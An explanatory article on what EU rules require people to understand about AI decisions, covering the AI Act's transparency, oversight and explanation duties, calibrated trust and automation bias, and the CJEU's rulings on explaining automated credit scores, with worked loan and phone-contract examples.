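# What AI rules require people to understand: explanation, human oversight and calibrated trust

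## The rules, the people they cover, and the meaning of calibrated trust

A growing number of laws require that people be able to understand, to some degree, an AI system's output or the part it played in a decision about them. The most detailed is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. European data protection law, South Korean law, and United States rules on credit, privacy and medical software contain similar duties.

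Lawmakers usually impose such duties in the hope that people who understand a system will use it better. A doctor who knows where a diagnostic program tends to go wrong should accept its results in most cases and catch its errors in the rest. Researchers who study automation call the doctor's attitude calibrated trust and the behaviour appropriate reliance. Whether the law can demand either from a company, and whether an authority could check, depends on what the two terms mean and who owes which duties to whom.

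### Roles and risk classes

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal use. Both definitions are in Article 3, whose current text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A software company that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the program is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms.

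Two more roles belong to individuals. The Act applies to "affected persons" in the EU but doesn't define them. Here, they are people about whom someone makes a decision with the help of an AI system, such as the job applicant. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to monitor a high-risk system and step in when needed, such as the recruiter who reads the program's ranking. ("Overseer" is shorthand for the Act's longer phrase about natural persons with human oversight.) An overseer usually works for the deployer, which trains her and sets the number of cases she must clear in an hour, while the provider designs the screen and so decides what she sees.

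The Act also sorts systems by risk. Article 5 bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. The strictest design duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts systems in this group that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task. The second group is AI that is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity check.

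Below the high-risk class, chatbots and systems that generate images, sound or text carry duties of disclosure. An ordinary spam filter carries almost none.

### Five duties about understanding

Five articles of the Act deal with what people should know or understand. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what those instructions must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can monitor them, notice faults and overrule them. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 50 requires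 providers to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system and to mark generated content so that machines can detect it, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and some other uses. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| Duty | Audience | Purpose | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
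| Article 4, literacy | Staff and others who operate AI for the organisation | General skill and awareness of risks | Before and during use |
| Article 13, information | Deployers | Reading the output correctly and using it appropriately | Before use |
| Article 14, oversight | Overseers | Noticing faults and stepping in | During use |
| Article 50, disclosure | People who talk to an AI system or meet its content | Knowing that AI is involved | At first contact |
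| Article 86, explanation | Affected persons | Learning how the decision came about | After the decision |

One document could hardly serve all of these readers. A hospital can use error rates by age group to decide whether to buy a program, but those rates are of little use to a patient. An explanation that reaches a refused applicant three weeks after the decision comes too late to help the loan officer make it.

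Of the rules in the table, only Articles 13 and 14 directly concern how well somebody uses a particular system's output at work, which makes them the most relevant to calibrated trust. A company satisfies Article 50 once people know that they are dealing with a machine, regardless of how they then treat its answers. Article 86 concerns decisions that have already been made.

### When the duties apply

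The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the EU's timetable. Commentaries give different dates for its adoption, perhaps because the process had several steps. According to the Official Journal, Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, the two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it was published on 24 July. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

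Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, and an amendment has since softened its wording. The old text obliged organisations to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Under the new text, they must take measures to support literacy, but nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. Stakeholders had told the legislators that a stringent duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small ones most. The legislators replaced a duty aimed at what people understand with a duty to make an effort, which is a small piece of evidence on the larger question.

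Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

The high-risk duties in Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late. Neither article binds anyone yet, so any account of how they work in practice is a forecast.

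Some systems will stay outside these duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Putting a single unit on the market is enough to secure this grace period for later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore escape Articles 13 and 14 for years. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. For software that its makers update every few weeks, much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

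By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the product laws listed in Annex I already protect people at least as well, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 13 and 14 and several others. Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to machinery, which the amendment moved to a separate part of the annex. The Commission will instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules.

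The date for Article 86 remains 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone its chapter. But the right concerns high-risk systems under Annex III, and the amendment postponed the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk. Lawyers can argue either way about whether an affected person can use the right before December 2027.

### Transparency, explanation, interpretation and understanding

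Discussions of AI law often use these four words interchangeably. The Act's list of definitions contains none of them. Recital 27, quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on an independent information site, describes transparency broadly, as covering traceability and explainability, people's awareness that they are dealing with AI, and information for deployers and affected persons. The aim is narrower for high-risk systems. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes design that lets deployers understand how a system works and evaluate it.

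Separating the words by what each describes makes them clearer. For example, an emergency department might use a program that reads wrist X-rays and reports whether a bone is broken.

Transparency is a property of the system and its documentation. It means that the relevant information exists and the people who need it can get it. For example, the maker of the X-ray program might publish how accurate it is, which hospitals supplied its training images and which kinds of patients it performs poorly on.

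An explanation is a statement to a particular person about why a particular output or decision came out as it did. For example, the program might outline the spot on the bone that most raised its score.

Interpretation is the reader's task of working out what an output means. If the program shows "0.7", the doctor has to know whether that means a 70% chance of a fracture or a score on some internal scale.

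Understanding is a lasting ability. A doctor who understands the program can say roughly when it will fail, including in cases she has not yet seen.

It is possible to have any one of these without the next. A hospital may hold two hundred pages of documentation and still have nothing that explains an individual patient's result. If the program outlines a spot on the bone, a junior doctor may take the outline for the fracture itself, when it marks only the area that influenced the score. Another doctor may read "0.7" correctly but not know that the program mistakes the growth plates in children's wrists for breaks. Conversely, a radiographer who has watched the program for two years may know its weak spots very well without having seen an explanation.

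An authority can ask to see documentation and explanations. Because interpretation and understanding take place in a person, an authority could check them only by testing that person or watching her work.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The usual source for the idea of calibrated trust is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review article by Lee and See, two engineers then at the University of Iowa. It brings together research on trust between people and research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control. Lee and See credit the idea of calibration to Bonnie Muir in 1987 and to Lee and Neville Moray in 1994, but later writers mostly cite the 2004 article.

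They begin by separating trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output or leaving it in control. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Other factors can interfere at each step. An operator may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long, or doubt it but use it anyway because she has forty more cases to get through. The example of the forty cases is not theirs, though they do name workload and self-confidence among the other factors.

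So a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a standard scale to sort participants by how complacent they were about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the complacent participants caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and the others caught 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect. This is one condition of one experiment, and Lee and See call the result unexpected, but it should worry anyone who proposes to check compliance with a survey.

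Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A person who overtrusts a system expects more than it can deliver, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A person who distrusts a good system expects too little of it and leaves it unused, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

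Suppose the X-ray program is right in 80 of 100 cases. The question is always yes or no, so a doctor who rejects the program's answer gives the opposite one. Anna always follows the program and gets 80 cases right. Boris always rejects its answer, so he is right only in the 20 cases where the program is wrong. (In practice, a doctor like Boris would ignore the program, and his results would depend on his own skill at reading X-rays.) Clara follows the program in the 80 cases where it is right and rejects its answer in the other 20, so she gets all 100 right. Only Clara shows appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

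Calibrated trust alone would not have produced her result. Suppose a fourth doctor, David, correctly believes that the program is right four times in five. He therefore follows it in 80 of 100 cases and overrules it in 20, but he can't tell which 20 to overrule. On average he will overrule 16 correct answers and only 4 wrong ones. He ends up with 64 + 4 = 68 correct answers, 12 fewer than Anna gets by accepting every output without thinking. If David can't tell good outputs from bad ones, and reads X-rays less well than the program does, his best policy is to follow it every time, as Anna does.

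Unlike David, Clara has a way to tell the cases apart. Lee and See also had terms for this. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions of a system and to particular moments, or only to the system as a whole. For example, Clara might trust the program on adults but doubt it on children. An explanation is useful if it helps her make that sort of distinction in the case at hand, but not if it merely makes the program look competent.

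Lee and See also thought that trust influences people most when a system is too complex to understand completely. They divided the information that supports trust into what the system does, how it works and what its designers meant it for. The instructions for use under Article 13 contain similar information, with accuracy figures, any capabilities for explaining outputs, and the intended purpose. Providers will therefore have to supply much of the information that supports trust, but it may not change what an overseer does with the next X-ray.

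The Act does not use the term calibrated trust. It comes nearest in Article 13, which refers to using an output appropriately, and in Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. These two kinds of reliance can differ, since Anna relies automatically in all 100 cases but over-relies in only 20. Article 14 has no matching words about people like Boris, who has no automation bias but rejects good advice, although a hospital full of such doctors would miss many fractures. Awareness is also a modest requirement, because Anna could pass a test on automation bias and still accept every output.

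An authority that wanted to check reliance itself would need more than a log of overrides. Clara and David each overrule the program 20 times in 100, so they look identical in such a log. To tell them apart, the authority needs the correct answer for every case, alongside the program's answer and the doctor's. A later scan will often supply the correct answer for a wrist, but there may never be one for an applicant whom nobody hired or a borrower who never got the loan.

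## A refused phone contract: what the EU Court of Justice counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her too great a risk. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know why. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts. The ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what the EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to tell someone about an automated decision. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, the GDPR already applies to companies.

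### From the refusal to Luxembourg

The credit check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a firm that assesses people's creditworthiness. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her any more than it already had. It had provided only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

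On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had infringed the GDPR. The decision became final, but D&B still told CK nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make D&B comply. The city refused because it thought D&B had already said enough, so she took the matter to the Administrative Court of Vienna. That court had to decide exactly what D&B must do, and appointed an expert.

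The expert said D&B should disclose the data about CK that it had used (her date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, D&B should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

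The score that D&B sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that the right to an explanation is useless if a company can send a false one and the recipient has no way to notice. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" must contain, whether the recipient must be able to verify it, and what happens if it includes trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her final decision.

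### Articles 15 and 22, and an old dispute

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

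Under the right of access in Article 15, a person can ask a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) which data about her it processes. For automated decisions under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Scholars argued for years about whether these provisions amount to a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in Recital 71, and recitals aren't legally binding. Article 22 lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but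 not a right to an explanation. They read Article 15(1)(h) as a right to learn how a system works in general, which would let a company describe its scoring method without explaining why a particular customer failed. The CJEU has now decided against them on the main point, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The Court's adviser in the case had already taken this view in the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024).

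### When a score is already a decision

D&B only calculated a score, and the operator turned CK away. A credit agency in that position could say that it decides nothing, and a lender could say that one of its employees made the decision. The CJEU had dealt with this problem fourteen months earlier in a German case, and CK's case was paused for over a year to await the outcome.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for Article 22 to apply: a decision about an individual, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The Court had to determine whether the score itself could count as the decision. Nobody disputed that software alone produced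 the score, or that refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had reported that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency wouldn't have to explain it, because the agency would have decided nothing. The lender would have to explain at most its own part, and it usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. After SCHUFA, the duty falls on the firm that can explain the score, which is why CK could demand an explanation from D&B.

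The "draws strongly" test measures how much the lender relies on the score, not whether that reliance is justified. If a loan officer follows every score, as Anna follows the X-ray program, the score counts as a decision even if the scores are excellent. The Court also didn't set a threshold. Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" was enough, but the ruling doesn't settle whether a lender that departs from one low score in five also draws strongly on the score.

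Data protection authorities' joint 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who sees only a score and a button marked "confirm" would meet neither requirement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar idea to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic.

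An authority can check some of this from records, such as how long reviewers spend on a case, what they see, and how often they depart from the score. But a lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to welcome any overrides, even random ones like David's, because they would make him look more meaningfully involved than Anna.

If the human involvement is real, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the right the CJEU recognised in CK's case doesn't clearly apply either. Article 86 of the AI Act was written for some of those cases.

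### What the explanation must contain

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents in other language versions of the GDPR differ in meaning. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words mean "important". The English and German words suggest that the information is both understandable and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to fit all of them. It also read "logic" broadly, as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to reach a result.

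On its own, that reading might have led to something like the expert's list. But the Court also applied Article 12 of the GDPR to explanations, which requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. Both may be complete and accurate, but most recipients couldn't use them.

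The purpose of the right determines what must remain after this shortening. A person can't sensibly give her view of a decision or contest it unless she understands the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can tell which of her data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The judgment doesn't put it in those words, but describing the procedure seems to require it. A company must give this explanation even if its calculations are complex.

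The words "actually applied" mattered for CK because her score was good but she was refused a contract. The Court said she can demand the profile D&B actually produced for the operator. If that profile differs from the result D&B sent her, D&B must explain how it arrived at the profile. An account of a calculation that played no part in the decision does not legally count as an explanation, even if it is clear and plausible.

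The Court also suggested one form an explanation might take. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with one fewer unpaid bill, you would have got the contract". The Court left that decision to the Vienna court. It did not say that companies must give counterfactuals or that one will always be enough.

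### Three answers to a refused customer

Suppose a scoring firm starts every applicant at 70 points, subtracts points for risk factors, and recommends a phone contract for anyone with at least 50. Eva loses 14 points for an unpaid bill, 9 for having had three addresses in two years and 5 for being under 25. She ends up with 42, the phone operator refuses her, and she asks the scoring firm why.

Telling Eva that the firm weighs socio-demographic data by a recognised statistical method would be a poor answer, because she would not learn which data it used. Sending her the formula, with its variable names and coefficients, would be just as poor. It contains everything she needs, but it would help her only if she could work it out for herself.

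A better answer would say that the firm looked at her payment history, addresses and age, and that all three lowered her score. Eva would then know which data to check, but not whether any of them changed the outcome, or whether it is worth spending a month getting a shop to withdraw a claim.

A sufficient answer might read like this:

> You reached 42 points, and we recommend a contract at 50 or more. We subtracted 14 points for a €38 bill that a sports shop reported as unpaid in March, 9 points because we have three addresses for you in the past two years, and 5 points because you are under 25. Without the unpaid bill you would have had 56 points, and with a single address 51. Either would have been enough. If you had been 25 or older and nothing else had changed, you would have had 47 points, which is still too few.

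Eva might reply that she paid the bill in April, or that two of the three addresses are the same building with the street name spelled differently. Either correction would get her the contract, and she can raise it with a person at the firm. The letter does what the Court wanted of an explanation, although a national court would make the final decision on whether it is enough.

An authority could check the letter without meeting Eva, by running the score again without the unpaid bill and seeing whether it comes out at 56. The Court didn't require anyone to test whether Eva understood the letter. Its standard is whether a person could use what the company sends. How far Eva trusts the firm doesn't matter either, because she needs to be able to catch an error in one decision that has already gone against her. The doctor with the X-ray program, by contrast, needs to know when to rely on the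 program's future outputs.

### Trade secrets

Eva's letter reveals part of the firm's scoring table, which the firm may have spent years developing. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. D&B argued that its method was protected. Austrian law supported D&B because it generally excluded access where an answer would compromise a business or trade secret.

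The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. Companies have a legitimate interest in their secrets, and the right of access should not harm the rights of others. But a legislature can't decide in advance how to resolve that conflict in every case, and the person should not be left with no information.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A company can therefore no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by declaring its formula secret.

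This also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. The CJEU did not say that CK must be able to verify everything herself, and it did not endorse the expert's plan to give her a year of scores. She has a right to check that her own data are correct, but an authority with access to the model can judge far better than a customer whether the firm really calculated as it says. However, most people will never bring a case, so few explanations will be checked this way.

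A counterfactual can also ease the conflict. The firm could leave the point values out of Eva's letter and still tell her that she would have got the contract if not for the unpaid bill. She would still get most of what she needs, and the firm would reveal much less of its table.

### What remains open for complex models

Eva's score is a sum of a few deductions, so a short letter can be complete and true. Many modern models combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of each depends on the others. A firm using such a model must describe what it "actually applied", but an exact description would be the formula or list of steps that the Court considers too complex to count as an explanation. Anything shorter is a simplification, and the judgment does not specify how far a simplification may depart from the model.

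The judgment can be read in at least two ways. On the lenient reading, an approximate explanation is enough if it gives the person the main reasons and lets her contest the decision. On the strict reading, a company that can't give a short and true account of a model must not use it for decisions under Article 22, because complexity is no excuse. The lenient reading fits the passage on counterfactuals better, since a counterfactual leaves most of the model undescribed. The strict reading fits the words "actually applied" better, and CK's contradictory scores show why those words are needed. The Court didn't have to choose between the readings, because nobody asked it about a model that its own makers can't summarise.

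The judgment also left open which counterfactuals a company should give. When a model has hundreds of inputs, thousands of different changes might have turned a refusal into an acceptance. A firm could pick one that is true but useless, such as being ten years older, or one that steers attention away from a factor it would rather not discuss. The Vienna court had asked whether a company must disclose, among other things, the parameters behind a rating, their origin and their influence on the result. The CJEU gave one general answer instead of addressing each item. The judgment doesn't address the technical question of whether existing methods can find reliable counterfactuals for such models at all.

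### After the judgment

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to the Administrative Court in Vienna. That court has to decide what specific steps D&B must take to meet the general standard. Other national courts must follow the same interpretation in similar cases, but each will have to judge whether a given letter is concise and intelligible enough.

By early December 2026 the EU had changed neither Article 15 nor Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission presented its GDPR amendments in November 2025, in a proposal separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

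The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may take them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that the member states' first compromise appeared to drop this change. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept a narrower clarification in its recitals that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier to justify automated credit checks. The draft retains the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which the explanation the CJEU requires is meant to serve.

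The June draft leaves Article 15 unchanged but amends Article 12, which governs how companies respond to requests. The amendment would let companies charge for or refuse requests that they can show to be abusive, such as when a person offers to withdraw her request in return for some benefit. The position agreed in October still includes changes on "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

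Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a study by trade union researchers who fear that the reform will weaken workers' rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend themselves. Much will depend on where legislators draw the line between abuse and an ordinary dispute. People like CK usually ask for an explanation because they want to challenge a decision, and a company may see such a request as hostile even when it isn't abusive.

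## A refused loan: the AI Act's right to an explanation

Farid, a self-employed joiner, asks his bank for a €20,000 loan to buy a van. The bank's credit-scoring program, which it bought from a software company, estimates a 14% chance that he will fall three months behind on his payments. The bank normally refuses anyone above 10%. Its loan officer, Greta, may still approve these applications if she records her reasons, and she approves about one in four. She reads Farid's accounts and turns him down.

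Greta has a real say in the decision, so the GDPR right that CK won against D&B probably doesn't cover Farid, but Article 86 of the AI Act might. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets affected people get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

### The conditions, applied to Farid

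The decision has to come from the deployer, which here is the bank, because it uses the program under its own authority. Farid must therefore ask the bank, not the software company, for an explanation. If the bank had bought only a finished score from a credit agency, it would be less clear whom he should ask, because the agency would run the system while the bank made the decision. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report by Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, argues that he could probably ask the agency, since a score can itself be a decision that prepares the main one. But the agency could explain only the score, because it wouldn't know how Greta had read his accounts.

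The bank must also have based its decision on the system's output. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. Recital 171 is narrower, describing decisions "based mainly upon" the output. Hospes and colleagues consider any significant influence on the outcome sufficient, and cite a CJEU ruling that a preamble can't override the articles it introduces. Under the recital's wording, the right would also add little in lending, because a bank that decides mainly by a score "draws strongly" on it, and after SCHUFA the GDPR already covers that case.

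Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Nizioł (2025) points out in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* that Article 86 doesn't cover a system that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk class. The bank can't use that exemption, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and estimating Farid's chance of default is profiling.

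A similar case could still fall outside the right for two reasons. First, a simple table of points, like the one that lost Eva her phone contract, may not be an AI system, since the Act's definition leaves the boundary unclear. Second, Farid applied in his own name. If he traded through a one-person company and the company applied, the entry on credit scoring would not cover the application, because it mentions only natural persons. Hospes and colleagues think it inappropriate to treat companies and natural persons differently and recommend assuming that companies can use Article 86, but the entry would still cover only natural persons.

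Finally, the decision must have legal effects on Farid or affect him in a similarly significant way, and he must consider its impact on his health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. Nizioł emphasises that the person affected judges whether the impact is adverse, and concludes that the right could cover almost every decision made with a high-risk system. That may go too far, because a court could still decide for itself whether the effect is significant.

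Commentators also disagree about whether purely financial losses count. The European Parliament's draft covered harm to "socio-economic well-being", which the final text omits. Hospes and colleagues think the answer depends largely on the type and extent of the loss. Farid has a fairly good case, since he needs the van for work and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. It would help to explain this in his request. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses from the same Austrian project, says applicants are expected to describe how a decision affects them unless the effect is obvious.

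### What the bank owes Farid

To explain the system's role, the bank has to describe its procedure. According to Hospes and colleagues, this includes at what stage the bank used the program and for what purpose, how much of the decision the program determined, how free Greta was to depart from its output, and how she used that freedom in Farid's case. The Act doesn't define the "main elements" of the decision, but they presumably include the most important factors behind it and the data about Farid it was based on.

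Both parts concern the bank's decision, not just the program's output. Suppose another joiner, Hanna, also gets an estimate of 14%, but has a relative who guarantees her loan, so Greta approves it. Even a perfect account of the model's internals couldn't explain why Greta refused Farid and accepted Hanna, because the model gave them the same estimate.

A short answer to Farid might read like this:

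> We used a credit-scoring program, which estimated a 14% chance that you would fall three months behind on this loan. We normally refuse applications above 10%. The program does not make the final decision. Our loan officers can approve a loan above the limit, and do so for about one in four such applicants. Greta Maier reviewed your accounts and decided not to approve yours. The program's estimate was high mainly because your income fell by a third last year and you used your whole overdraft in five of the past six months. If you had used all of it in only two of those months, the estimate would have been 9%. Ms Maier also took into account that the customer who brought in 60% of your income has not renewed its contract, which the program had no information about. If any of these facts are wrong, or if you have found new work, you can write to her and she will look at your application again.

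The first paragraph describes the program's role and the second gives the main elements. Farid can now dispute the overdraft figures or send in a new contract. He doesn't learn whether the program is a neural network or a set of decision trees, but he could do little with that information.

For this letter to be true, Greta has to note her reasons when she decides. If she reconstructs them a month later, when Farid's request arrives, the bank may send him reasons that sound plausible but played no part in the refusal.

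An authority could check from the bank's records whether its officers approve one in four applicants above the limit, but it would need more than those records to tell whether they approve the right ones. Article 86 requires the bank to describe how it relied on the program, but not to show that it was right to do so.

### How much detail is enough

The Austrian manual recommends a longer answer. Besides giving the data, the criteria and their weights, the bank would describe roughly how the algorithm works and how the refusal might affect Farid, for example his access to other services. It would also rate the system's influence as low, medium or high. The manual also suggests naming the people responsible, stating the legal basis and telling Farid he can complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Article 86 doesn't mention these last three items.

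"Medium influence" is vague and would help Farid less than the share of applicants whom officers approve above the limit, which gives him some idea of how much Greta's judgement matters. The weights are more contentious. Hospes and colleagues report that Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, doesn't think Article 86 generally requires a company to identify the most influential input features, but accepts that it must if they are among the main elements of the decision. In a credit decision, they usually are. If the bank left out the overdraft, Farid wouldn't know what to correct.

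Parliament's draft explicitly included the "related input data", but the final text does not. Hospes and colleagues argue that this omission doesn't allow the bank to withhold the data, because under Recital 171 the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and Farid can't contest a figure without seeing it.

BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, takes that purpose further in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as missing human oversight or biased data, and complain to the authority. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked and, if they think they owe no explanation, to say why within a short deadline. BEUC cites the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that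 a person's other rights determine what that person needs to see. For example, someone with a right to correction needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors used in the decision.

A letter to one applicant can do part of this. If nobody had reviewed the score, an honest description of the procedure would reveal that. But Farid could hardly tell from his own letter whether the program underrates, say, applicants with foreign names. That would require comparing many decisions, which a market surveillance authority is much better placed to do.

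### What the GDPR leaves over

Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. A rule that lets police withhold details of an open investigation might be one. The Austrian manual also mentions trade secrets in this context, but says companies must not use them to refuse all information, which matches the CJEU's ruling in CK's case.

Under Article 86(3), which is more contentious, the right applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The drafting history supports that reading. Parliament's draft included a sentence applying the new right regardless of Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 of the GDPR, but the legislators replaced it with the present rule.

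Hospes and colleagues think the two rights can exist side by side. They point out that the GDPR doesn't explicitly require a company to explain the system's role in the procedure, so EU law doesn't "otherwise" provide that explanation. The words "to the extent" support their view, because they suggest that the GDPR displaces Article 86 only where the two overlap. The deleted sentence is weaker evidence, since the legislators may only have wanted to avoid duplicate answers.

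The dispute matters less to Farid than it seems. If Greta really reviews the decisions, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply, which leaves only Article 86. If she merely confirms scores, he can use the GDPR, and the dispute is only about whether the bank must also describe the program's role. He won't know how Greta works until he gets an explanation, so he should invoke both rights. The manual advises companies to answer under both if a request doesn't specify one.

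If Farid had wanted the money for a new kitchen, he would have been a consumer, and a third law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, would have applied. It entitles consumers to an explanation when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person also takes part. Under Article 86(3), the AI Act may therefore add little for ordinary consumer loans.

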